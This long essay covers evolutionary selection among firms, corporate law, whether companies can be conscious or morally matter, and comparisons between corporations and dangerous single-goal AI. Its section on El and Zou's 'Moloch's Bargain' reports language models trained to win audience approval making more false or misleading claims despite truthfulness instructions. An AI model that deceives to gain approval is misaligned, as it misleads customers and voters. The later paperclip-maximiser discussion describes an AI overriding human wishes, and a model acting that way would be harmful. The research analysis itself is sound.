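
In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that real firms don't copy themselves accurately enough for selection to build up over many generations. Firms compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms, but a spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because a company's character depends heavily on its senior people and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If great-great-grandchildren no longer resemble their great-great-grandparents, selection can build up over only about four generations. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage has the 768 generations it needs to spread, and then another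 gene that depends on it can arise.

Yudkowsky accepted that the companies we see are more likely to be competent because incompetent ones go bust. He compared this to how we are more likely to see stars that burn for a long time. A long-lived star doesn't make other stars burn longer, and nobody expects stars to develop complicated organs for saving fuel. He thought that people design the complicated features of companies, and that whether a company goes bankrupt adds only a little information to what the designers put in.

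This seems right about complicated features such as the assembly line, which did not arise through bankruptcies. But skipping a safety test is simple, and competition can spread a practice even if it could never have produced it. One reader made a similar point under Yudkowsky's post, that a single step of selection could have dramatic results if a dangerous variant already existed. An existing firm can also spread its habits without offspring, by opening new branches and training the staff.

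Firms also copy one another. Alchian thought that much of what looks like unthinking custom in business, such as a conventional mark-up on prices, is imitation of firms that have done well. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection, and added that people who copy badly sometimes innovate by accident. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) likewise describes organisations as inheriting knowledge from earlier generations and from other organisations.

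Copying of this kind could strengthen selection. In the example, switching held the corner-cutters back because firms switched in both directions. If instead 5% of careful firms copied the corner-cutters each year and none switched back, the corner-cutters' share would reach 91% after 20 years, compared with 72% without copying. But copying can be slow even when a practice works. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control even after W. Edwards Deming and others had promoted it for half a century.

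### Selection inside the firm

Selection can also work on the people or practices within a company, and it may pull in the opposite direction from competition between companies. Biologists call this multilevel selection. Harré splits the Price equation accordingly:

w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) between firms + average Cov(w, z) within firms

Suppose two firms have 100 salespeople each. The first has 80 honest sellers and 20 pushy ones, and the second has 20 honest and 80 pushy. In both firms the pushy sellers win more bonuses, so managers hire more people like them. But customers prefer the first firm, so it grows faster. A year later it has 96 honest sellers and 25 pushy ones, while the second has 20 honest and 84 pushy. The honest share has fallen within each firm but risen from 50% to 51.6% across both firms combined. Competition between the firms raised it by 2.3 percentage points, and bonus-driven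 hiring within them lowered it by 0.7.

The example depends on customers noticing how the firms treat them. If they couldn't tell, the firms would grow at the same rate and only the bonuses would matter. Wells Fargo's sales targets rewarded staff for opening accounts. Customers who didn't know about an extra account had no reason to leave, so competition between banks could do little about conduct they hadn't discovered.

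### Survivors that do not maximise profit

Even where firms do pass on their practices, the survivors may not be the profit-maximisers Friedman expected. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can improve its chances of survival relative to its rivals by giving up some profit, if this hurts them more.

Suppose two plants sell ice in a town where the price per tonne, in dollars, is 120 minus the number of tonnes on sale each week. Each plant's only costs are a fixed $1,000 a week. If each sells 40 tonnes, the price is $40 and each makes $600 a week. Neither can earn more by changing its own output. But if one plant raises its output to 60 tonnes and the other stays at 40, the price drops to $20. The first plant then makes only $200 a week, while the second loses $200 and will eventually close. The surviving plant is the one that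 didn't maximise its weekly profit. Its owner may have expected to gain a monopoly, and a patient profit maximiser might do the same. Either way, competition has rewarded the plant for harming its rival, without making it any better at producing ice.

In Dutta and Radner's model (*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, 1999), a firm that maximises profit is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some other firms may last for ever. Profit here means the money a firm pays its investors, with later payments counting for less. Money kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, but investors have to wait for it. Above a certain level of reserves, investors would rather have the next dollar now, so a profit-maximising firm pays out everything above that level. Sooner or later, a run of losses uses up what is left.

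In a simple version of the model, a firm starts with $5 million and each year has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million and a 40% chance of losing $1 million. If it pays out everything above $5 million, it will fail after 74 years on average, but if it keeps everything, it has only a 13% chance of ever failing. Few people would invest in a firm that never pays them anything, but Dutta and Radner prove that a firm can pay investors steadily, at a rate below its average earnings, and still have some chance of surviving for ever. Such a firm can raise money if its business is good enough to give investors the usual market return without paying out all it could. If some firms like this start up in every period alongside profit maximisers, the maximisers' share of the surviving firms eventually shrinks to almost nothing.

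That may take a very long time, and the model leaves out takeovers. A company with large reserves can attract a buyer who would pay them out. Dutta and Radner also concede that the market would select profit maximisers if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit. *Optimality and natural selection in markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) uses a different model and finds that selection does favour profit-maximising firms, although markets still don't end up behaving as they would if every firm maximised profit. The models differ on which firms survive, but a firm that keeps losing money doesn't have much chance in any of them. A cautious firm has more freedom than Friedman allowed, but only once it has earned a large reserve.

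### How hard do markets select?

Companies disappear often enough for selection to be possible. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that about half were gone within a decade. But many of these had merged or been bought, which can be a success for the owners. The risk of disappearing was also about the same for old companies as for young ones. If markets were steadily removing weak companies, the survivors should have become safer with age. Perhaps whatever made a company strong in one decade gave it little protection in the next.

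Inefficient producers can survive for a long time alongside efficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Chad Syverson, 2011) reports that in a typical narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. This gap could hardly exist if competition quickly removed all but the best. The paper also reports that plants carry over roughly 60 to 80% of a productivity advantage from one year to the next, so productivity is inherited, but only partly. In the corner-cutting example, 80% corresponds to 10% of each type switching every year, which would leave the corner-cutters with a 55% share. Corner-cutting may persist better or worse than productivity does, and that would change the result a good deal.

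Competition also selects for profitability rather than efficiency itself. An ice plant may survive because it makes more ice from the same electricity, because customers prefer its ice, or because it is the only one near the harbour and can charge more. Studies that measure output in dollars can't separate these reasons. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) examines industries where prices and quantities can be observed separately. Plants that were physically more efficient tended to charge less, whereas plants that looked productive in dollars tended to charge more. Earlier studies had therefore understated how much efficiency and demand each affect a plant's survival.

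### When customers want the firm to cheat

Competition usually pushes firms to give customers what they want, which becomes a problem when customers want something that harms other people. Drivers in New York State have to take their cars to private garages for emissions tests, and most would like to pass even if their cars pollute too much. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied about 28 million of these tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could compete by being lenient but not by charging less. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and the garage then risked losing repair work worth far more than the test.

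Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Since 93% of cars passed overall, this is equivalent to about one in every hundred failures becoming a pass. The result held when Bennett and colleagues controlled for mileage, neighbourhood, year, make and model.

Garages with more competitors nearby might pass more cars because the cars there are cleaner, or because the garages learn tricks from their neighbours. To check, the researchers looked at facilities that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of the police or a university. These have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when there were other garages nearby. The researchers also compared older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer just before the test, but this leaves some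 of the car's self-checks incomplete. Cars from 2000 or earlier could pass with two incomplete checks and newer cars with only one, so the trick was easier on the older cars. Competition increased leniency more for those cars, which is hard to explain unless some garages were cheating.

New garages were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. This suggests that new owners chose to be lenient because they needed customers. If leniency had spread because strict garages closed, we would expect the established garages, as the survivors, to be the more lenient ones. The state could also make leniency riskier. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 audits, revoked the testing licences of 66 facilities and suspended those of another 109.

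Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a similar link between fiercer competition and more cheating on emissions among car manufacturers. Neither finding means that competition makes firms dishonest in general. A garage that fitted bad brakes would probably lose customers to its neighbours, because drivers suffer from bad brakes themselves. But most of the people who breathe a car's fumes have no say in which garage tests it.

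### Does the law require companies to maximise profit?

People sometimes say that US law obliges companies to maximise returns to shareholders. They usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends and said that he wanted to employ more people and make cars cheaper. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and ordered Ford to pay out about $19 million. But it refused to stop him from expanding his factories, because judges are not business experts.

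Later courts have mostly followed that second part. Under the business judgment rule, a US court will normally leave a decision alone if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest. In 1968 an Illinois court dismissed a complaint from a shareholder in the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team whose president refused to install floodlights. He reportedly thought that baseball was a daytime sport and that night games would harm the neighbourhood. The shareholder argued that the team was losing money as a result, but the court would not overrule the directors.

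The law does set some limits. In Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies, directors who are selling control of a company for cash must try to get the best price for its shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court also ruled against the controlling shareholders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site. They had openly defended a measure against eBay, a minority shareholder, as a way to protect the site's community-minded culture at the expense of shareholder value. Directors who said that raising wages would keep good staff would have been much safer, even if they also cared about their staff. But the US Supreme Court remarked in 2014 that corporate law does not require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". Many states explicitly allow directors to consider employees and communities, and founders can choose a type of corporation whose charter includes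 a public purpose.

The legal duty to shareholders is too loose to explain why a company would try to get as much money as possible from its customers. Pay linked to the share price, investors who can replace the board, and rivals with lower costs probably explain more. Changing the legal duty would therefore leave much of the pressure in place.

### Training language models to win customers

Researchers can't rerun an industry's history to see what competition did to it, but they can set up variation, selection and inheritance with language models. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete for an audience's approval.

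The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people with different personalities who each gave their thoughts and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the 20 people's comments. El and Zou tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items for each task, and used a stronger model, GPT-4o, to check the messages against the source material.

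The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean that the training made no difference.

| Job and model | Win rate against the original model | Messages with false or misleading claims, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
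| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Populist language in the campaign statements also increased, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. Some of the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. When El and Zou showed pairs of sales texts to human participants, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version to the original model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

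The paper's summary makes the trade-off sound steeper than this. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% is a rise from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about three more in a thousand. False claims in Qwen's social media posts almost tripled, which is the largest change and much harder to dismiss.

It is less clear that the models made things up because it won votes. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won more often, and Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. Training a model on its own writing might make it careless with facts regardless of which version the audience preferred. Someone could test this by training a model on versions picked at random and checking whether it makes up as much.

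The experiment does avoid Yudkowsky's objection about copying. A firm that tries to reproduce its best salesman gets someone a bit like him, but a trained model can write all of the firm's pitches, and a perfect copy can write another company's. This difference matters more if firms hand most of their work to such systems.

The simulated market also gave sellers much less reason to be honest than most real markets do. The audience saw only the messages, so it could never catch a false one or hold it against the seller later. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In a real market, a customer who received a hard plastic case would notice and might send it back. In another example, a post said that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. Hardly anyone who read that post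 would find out, even in a real market.

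## Could a company be conscious or matter morally?

Philosophers use the term "phenomenal consciousness" for having experiences. Thomas Nagel's test is whether there is something it is like to be a given creature, as there presumably is for a bat but not for a chair. Whether companies are conscious in this sense matters because many philosophers think that only a being with experiences can be wronged for its own sake.

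Showing that a company is intelligent or an agent doesn't settle whether it is conscious or matters morally. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) separates experience from awareness, which means having information and being able to use and report it. A company can be aware of a scandal in this sense if complaints reach the board, the board changes a policy, and a spokesperson explains why. List also compares his university's vacation to sleep, because its offices close and its email servers send automatic replies, but a scandal in the press would wake it up.

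All this concerns how the university functions. We can imagine, without contradiction, something that functions exactly as a person does and feels nothing. So to decide whether a company has experiences, we need a principle linking how a system works to whether it feels anything. Philosophers disagree about which principle is right.

### An argument about the United States

Materialists hold that people are conscious because the matter in them is organised in the right way, not because they have souls. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that this common view has a very odd consequence. His argument runs as follows:

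1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence.
2. Aliens who talked and behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
3. It would make no difference if those aliens' bodies were in separate pieces, or if their brains consisted of smaller animals.
4. A materialist should therefore accept that a group spread out in space can be conscious, even if it is no cleverer than a rabbit.
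5. The United States has the features that materialists usually give as the reason why brains are conscious.

Two invented species support the third step. Supersquids keep most of their brains in a thousand detachable tentacles. They can send these off to hunt while light signals keep the whole animal thinking as one. Antheads look like woolly mammoths but have ten million insects in their heads instead of neurons. An anthead can appreciate Shakespeare, though none of its insects knows who he was. If antheads lived next door and conversed well, most people would take them to be conscious.

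For the last step, Schwitzgebel points out that the United States responds flexibly to threats and opportunities. Its army, for example, goes around mountains in its path. The country also monitors itself: the Census Bureau counts the population, and the Pentagon keeps track of the army. He then compares the amount of information in a brain with the amount exchanged between people in the country. A brain has about 100 billion neurons with about a thousand connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The country has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells per eye. If 1/300 of what those cells pick up counts as information from other people, the total is also 10¹⁴.

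This count is generous, because attention filters out almost everything that reaches a person's eyes. Schwitzgebel replies that much the same is true of signals between neurons. He also accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough for consciousness, since a huge computer download wouldn't be conscious. The information has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, and he thinks that in the United States it does. He is unsure whether his argument is a reason to believe that the country is conscious, a challenge to materialists to say what it lacks, or a warning against trying to build a theory of consciousness for every possible being.

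### From a country to a company

Schwitzgebel asks whether ExxonMobil would be conscious too, and says he doesn't know. By his method of counting, a company with 60,000 employees has about 20 billion connections, 5,000 times fewer than a human brain. But he notes that a mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons. At a thousand connections each, that makes at most 100 billion connections, which a company with 300,000 employees would match, so size alone doesn't rule out consciousness in the largest companies.

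Density is a bigger problem. Most of the people an American sees and talks to are also in the United States, but an employee spends most of her life with people from outside the company. Even at work, much of what she reads comes from customers and suppliers. A fraction of 1/300 may be reasonable for the country but is probably much too high for a company.

An objection from the philosopher Fred Dretske is also stronger against companies than against countries. A thermometer's readings have meaning only for the people who use it, so calling a column of mercury a thermometer doesn't make it conscious. Dretske thought that the United States' representations similarly depend on people's minds. Schwitzgebel answers that the citizens are parts of the country, not outsiders who use it. That reply works less well for a bakery, whose accounts mean what they do partly because outsiders such as banks,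 courts and tax inspectors treat them as accounts.

### People who imitate neurons

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China communicating in a network organised like a human brain. He thought it absurd to suppose that this nation would have experiences of its own. If he was right, organisation isn't enough for consciousness, and something about human biology may also matter.

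Schwitzgebel replies that common sense supports the idea that the aliens are conscious as strongly as it opposes the idea that Block's nation is. People would judge a talkative Martian to be conscious without asking what was in its head. Block therefore can't insist that consciousness requires human neurons, and he doesn't say what other feature neurons have that people passing messages lack. Speed is one possibility. A neuron can fire every few milliseconds, while a person might need a second to pass on a message, so a one-second thought would take the nation several minutes. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness depends on fast, closely synchronised signals. But that would exclude an alien who thought slowly and otherwise talked just like us, and it is hard to see why slowness should matter so much.

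Block's nation is a much better candidate for consciousness than any company, because it copies the brain's wiring, whereas a company is organized into departments and managers. In his 2021 paper on groups and AI, List allows that Block's nation might conceivably be conscious but says that real companies do not remotely resemble it. Someone can therefore reject Block's intuition and still deny that a company such as Toyota is conscious.

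### How integrated is a company?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory offers a way to compare brains with companies. It says that a system is conscious to the degree that it integrates information, which the theory measures with a number called Φ (phi). To find Φ, we look for the place where the system comes apart most easily and ask how much each side still depends on the other. List uses a simplified version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who does not accept the theory:

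Φ = the lowest value of [EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)] / (size of the smaller part), over all ways of splitting the system into parts A and B

EI(A→B) is how uncertain we are, in bits, about what B will do next if we know B's present state but set A's at random.

Suppose four clerks sit in a circle, each with a lamp that is on or off. Every minute, each clerk sets her lamp to match her left-hand neighbour's from a minute before. The easiest way to split the circle is into two pairs of neighbours. Each pair depends on the other for one lamp, so Φ is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. If there are 1,000 clerks in the circle, cutting it in half still breaks only two links, and Φ falls to 2/500, or 0.004. If the clerks work in pairs and each copies only her partner, Φ is zero. Adding people can lower Φ unless the links between them also increase.

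List gives three reasons to expect a low Φ in a real company. First, a company's units mostly work independently, so the division of labour that lets an aircraft maker do more than any one engineer also keeps its Φ low. Second, if some members of a board began to act at random, the others would still act sensibly, so they don't depend on one another as parts of a brain do. Third, most of a company's thinking happens inside individual heads.

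David Chalmers had raised a version of the third reason with Schwitzgebel, without endorsing it. Schwitzgebel replied that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may also belong mostly to one part of its visual system, which then passes on the result. This reply weakens the third reason but doesn't affect the first.

List estimates that a company's Φ is above zero but far below a mouse's, though nobody can draw a company's full wiring diagram to check. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that he dismisses group consciousness too quickly, because groups could in principle be integrated enough. That is compatible with his view of companies as they are now. A more serious worry is that the theory behind Φ may be wrong. Aaronson described a possible machine that does only routine arithmetic but has an enormous Φ. List can accept that example, because his argument requires a high Φ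 to be necessary for much consciousness, not sufficient. But someone who thinks Φ has nothing to do with consciousness has little reason to accept his conclusion.

### Can conscious parts make a conscious whole?

Integrated information theory also has an exclusion rule. When one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. An employee's brain almost certainly has a higher Φ than her company, so by this rule the company has no experiences, even if its Φ is large.

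Schwitzgebel argues that this rule has consequences at least as strange as a conscious country. An election with enough questions on the ballot might integrate more information than any voter's brain. All the voters would then lose consciousness at once, perhaps because of a single extra postal vote, though they would go on talking as before. One more email could have the same effect in a company. Tononi defends the rule by saying that we shouldn't assume more conscious beings than we need. But he grants a tiny amount of consciousness to a photodiode, so it is odd that he denies it to groups.

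Hilary Putnam had proposed a simpler rule in 1965 to exclude swarms of bees. He stipulated that nothing that can feel pain can consist of parts that can separately feel pain. Block replied by imagining that tiny conscious creatures get into your brain and take over the work of your neurons. You would behave exactly as before and insist that you were conscious, but by Putnam's rule you would feel nothing.

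The philosopher François Kammerer tried to find a better principle in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). In his reply, *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, Schwitzgebel doubts that Kammerer's principle excludes actual groups. He adds that the principle makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members' heads, and that it looks designed to get the desired answer.

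The principle that a conscious thing cannot have conscious parts is therefore a weak reason to deny that companies have experiences. Their loose organisation is a better reason, and makes it very unlikely that they feel much, if anything.

### What people think companies can feel

Block's argument and Putnam's both rely on the idea that a conscious group is absurd, so it matters how many people find it absurd. In experiments published in 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural sentences about a company sounded. People readily accepted that a company could intend to release a product, but found it odd to say that it was experiencing great joy. List reports that they were much less willing to attribute conscious states to groups than to attribute intentions without feelings.

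Adam Arico argued in 2010 that part of this difference came from the wording, because a sentence about a feeling sounds more natural when it mentions what the feeling is about. In 2013, Arico, Mark Phelan and Shaun Nichols argued that people who attribute mental states to a group are often talking about its members. Someone who says that a firm is upset may mean only that its staff are. Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian found in 2010 that resistance to group consciousness varied somewhat between cultures.

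These experiments measure people's intuitions about companies, so they can't show whether companies have experiences. But if the sense that group consciousness is absurd depends on wording and culture, it is poor evidence against conscious groups.

### Blame without welfare

A moral agent can be responsible for what it does, and a moral patient can itself be wronged. A company may be an agent without being a patient, unlike a newborn baby, who is a patient but not yet an agent.

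In his 2021 paper, List gives three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge right and wrong and act on that judgement, have the information it needs, and have control over its choice. A well-organised company might meet all three, unlike a hurricane. Suppose a sawmill's safety committee reports that the saws are dangerous, an ethics policy requires the firm to guard against serious dangers, and the board has the money to make the saws safe but spends it on a new car park. On List's view, even though the sawmill feels nothing, we can blame it as well as its directors.

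The philosopher Matthew Baddorf disagrees. He argues that anything with a mind must be phenomenally conscious, and that because groups aren't conscious in this sense, they can't be accountable in the way people are. Punishment shows why this is plausible. If a court fines the sawmill, the sawmill doesn't suffer or feel guilty. The shareholders lose money, and perhaps an employee who had nothing to do with the decision loses her job.

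The strength of this objection depends on what blame is for. Blaming a sawmill is pointless if it means wanting the sawmill to feel remorse, but blame can also mean demanding reasons, compensation and a change of policy, all of which a sawmill can provide. These are most of what injured workers can hope to get from a company, so it seems reasonable to keep this second kind of blame. Still, punishing the sawmill doesn't give it what it deserves in the way that punishing a cruel person might.

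List argues that companies differ from people because they lack experience, and that only beings that have experience, or could have it, can have rights for their own sake. A university may still have rights to own buildings and hire staff, because it needs those rights to teach people. By the same reasoning, a company should have a right to spend money on political campaigns only if this is good for people. The US Supreme Court protected such spending in *Citizens United* (2010), which List discusses.

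### Does a company have interests of its own?

Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, argues that a company could have well-being even if it has no experiences. That is impossible if well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. But some philosophers think that someone's life goes well when they get what they want, or when they have things like knowledge and achievement. If companies can have goals and reach them, those theories seem to imply that companies can have well-being. Other philosophers reply that achievements benefit someone only if she endorses them, and that endorsing something is partly a feeling.

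One of Takahashi's examples is a company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason. Its employees and shareholders are better off, but the company seems worse off because it has lost assets. If so, the company's interests aren't simply the sum of theirs. *What Is Group Well-Being?* (2022) sets out four views of how a group's well-being relates to its members', including that groups have no well-being and that a group's well-being is independent of its members'.

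One could answer that the pay rise harms other people, such as future employees who will lose their jobs when the money runs out. To avoid this complication, suppose that everyone at a bakery gets a better job, the owners get a good price for the ovens, and the customers prefer the shop next door. The bakery closes. No person is worse off, yet closing was in one sense bad for the bakery, which had aimed to stay open. So Takahashi seems right that a company's interests don't always reduce to those of its members. But this seems to give us no reason to keep the bakery open for its own sake. Rust is bad for a car in a similar sense, but we don't owe it to the car to prevent rust.

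Takahashi also tries to weaken the link between welfare and consciousness. He imagines Ian, who lives to 75 but spends sixty years in a vegetative state, unable to have experiences. We can still say that his life as a whole went badly. Takahashi proposes that a being can have well-being if it can be conscious or if one of its parts has well-being, which would mean that companies with human members can have it. The example is weak support for this proposal because Ian, unlike a company, had fifteen years of experiences and lost the chance of many more.

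### The same tests applied to AI

List applied his condition to AI as well as companies. He thought that neither companies nor the AI systems of 2021 had the dense internal feedback found in a mammal's brain, so neither had rights for their own sake. He doubted that anyone could organise a company as densely as a brain, but he thought engineers might build computers that way, and that those computers might be conscious.

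Other tests would count companies as conscious. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious if specialised parts send their results to a central exchange, which sends information back to all of them. Researchers have used this theory to assess AI systems. *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that a small office would meet this condition if ten employees worked on different parts of a problem and emailed daily reports to their boss, who made a decision and emailed them all back. The essay asks whether, if that were enough for experience, someone would have died when the company went out of business.

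A defender of the theory could say that an office handles too little information to be conscious. The essay answers that if a company would be conscious with a boss who read a million emails an hour, it is unclear why it wouldn't also be conscious, only a million times slower, with a boss who reads one. This doesn't refute the theory, but anyone who uses it to argue that an AI system is conscious should be ready to say the same of some offices.

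Ten AI agents reporting to an eleventh could have the same structure as the office. Whether such a team might be conscious depends on which condition we use, and the answer isn't always the same as for a company. The table assumes that none of the agents has experiences of its own.

| Condition for consciousness | Does a company meet it? | Does Block's nation? | Does a team of AI agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
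| Flexible self-regulation and a lot of shared information | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| A central workspace | If organised that way | Yes | If organised that way |
| High integration | Very probably not | Possibly | Probably not, if the agents mostly work apart |
| No conscious parts | No | No | Yes |

Putnam's rule excludes a conscious company because its employees are conscious, but it doesn't rule out a conscious team of AI agents that feel nothing individually. Someone who uses the rule to dismiss conscious companies would need a separate reason to dismiss conscious teams of machines. List's point about loosely connected departments applies to both companies and teams of machines.

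The comparison may be less useful for responsibility. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that companies and AI agents differ too much for corporate responsibility to be a good model for AI. One difference is that when a company does wrong, usually some people inside it could have acted otherwise and can feel guilty. A team of only AI agents may have no such members, though people outside it will have built and deployed it.

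## Do companies show what a dangerous AI would be like?

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can improve its own abilities but never changes its goal, so it would eventually turn everything within reach into paperclips, including the people who built it. AI researchers use the example to show how a harmless-sounding goal could end in disaster if a capable enough machine pursued nothing else. In December 2017 two science-fiction writers argued that companies are already machines of this kind.

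### Strawberries and slow AI

Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) opens with a story Elon Musk told about an AI given the job of picking strawberries. To pick as many as possible, it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never stop to ask whether its plan was a good idea, as nearly every adult has done. Then he realised that corporations behave this way too. The people who run them can ask that question, but the market doesn't reward them for asking. One of his examples was Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans, then deducted the payments from their earnings.

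Chiang made two claims that are easy to confuse. His structural claim is that companies pursue a single measure, such as market share, whatever the effect on anyone else. His psychological claim is that technologists expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they run their own businesses that way, and so have created "a devil in their own image". Either claim could be true without the other. For example, companies might be as single-minded as he thought even if technologists feared AI for reasons unrelated to how they run their businesses.

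In a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, which Boing Boing (2017) linked with Chiang's essay, Charles Stross called corporations very old and very slow AIs. In his account, each has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or selling life insurance, and an implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without money goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing the overt goal, but sometimes they try to change their surroundings so that the money comes in anyway, for example by lobbying for laws that favour cars over trams.

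Stross used the comparison to make predictions about software, which Chiang hardly did. He didn't expect human-like AI soon, but he reasoned that the advertising industry already treated people's attention as something to maximise, so software paid for by advertising would show people whatever held their attention, including things that frightened or disgusted them. The comparison is sensible here because the software belongs to a company and earns its revenue. We can learn less from it about an AI that pursues goals no company gave it.

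Stross's most striking example is the car. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year, and he described these deaths as side effects of a drive to sell new cars. He admitted that car makers alone are not pure paperclip maximisers, and said we have to consider them together with oil companies, road builders and insurers. But the more industries he adds, the less the result resembles an agent with a goal. Oil companies want petrol to be expensive, car makers want it to be cheap, and nobody decides between them. Stross also conceded that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever the person currently in charge wants.

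### Knowing better and doing it anyway

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in 2018 with the Slate Star Codex post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted much of the structural claim. Evolution optimises for reproduction, politics for winning elections and capitalism for money. Alexander thought a future superintelligence would be another non-human optimiser of this kind, so he expected it to resemble companies in some ways.

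Alexander's explanation of the resemblance is better than Chiang's. Chiang thought that companies and the strawberry-picking AI both lack insight into what they are doing. Alexander pointed out that the people who make up Facebook know that friendships away from the screen matter, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Similarly, an AI could understand that nobody wants a planet of strawberries and still plant them. Chiang wrote that such an AI ought to realise that its plan was not in its own interests or anyone else's, but if strawberries are all it wants, the plan is in its interests. Stopping to think can show an agent that it is using the wrong method, but it gives the agent a reason to abandon its goal only if the agent also wants something else, as people nearly always do.

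Chiang's one argument about AI itself was that superintelligence is such a vague idea that we could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician who does nothing but prove theorems too abstract for people to follow. One Slate Star Codex reader replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume that most of them were safe to live with. Another said that if he cared only about theorems and were powerful enough, he would use the atoms in our bodies to extend his brain. These are good answers to Chiang, but they don't show that disaster is likely, because developers try to give an AI useful goals rather than choosing them at random. The dispute is about how well they will succeed.

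### Projection

Alexander objected most strongly to the way Chiang used the comparison to dismiss the fear of AI. He imagined someone arguing that fusion power stations would resemble stars, that stars are therefore the real fusion power stations, and that nobody will ever build one on Earth. A resemblance between two dangers doesn't disprove either of them. If anything, the existence of one makes the other a little easier to believe in.

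Alexander was equally unimpressed by the diagnosis of projection. He said he is very reluctant to make it even about his own patients, unless he knows them well. If a woman says she thinks her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist may decide that she is the one who hates them, and then be shocked to learn that the husband has been abusing them. Alexander added that the theory of AI risk came from Yudkowsky and the Oxford professor Bostrom, and that people such as the physicist Stephen Hawking supported it before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

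Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was really writing about capitalism and used the fear of AI only to illustrate it. That is a fair description of most of the essay. But Chiang also wrote that the technologists' fears, though probably genuine, don't therefore "reflect a real threat", and that we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind. To support those statements he needed an argument about machines, and his claim that the technologists are projecting is about people. At most, it weakens their testimony. If Musk were projecting, people who fear AI only because he does would have less reason to, but this wouldn't change the reasons of anyone who has followed Bostrom's arguments.

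### An economist's objections

The economist Joshua Gans criticised the essay on other grounds in Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*. Chiang had asked why Facebook did not sell a version without advertisements, and concluded that the company's goal was to show people advertisements. Gans thought Facebook simply didn't expect users to pay more for such a version than it could earn from advertisers. In his view, the company had found a balance and was nothing like a machine obsessed with placing ads.

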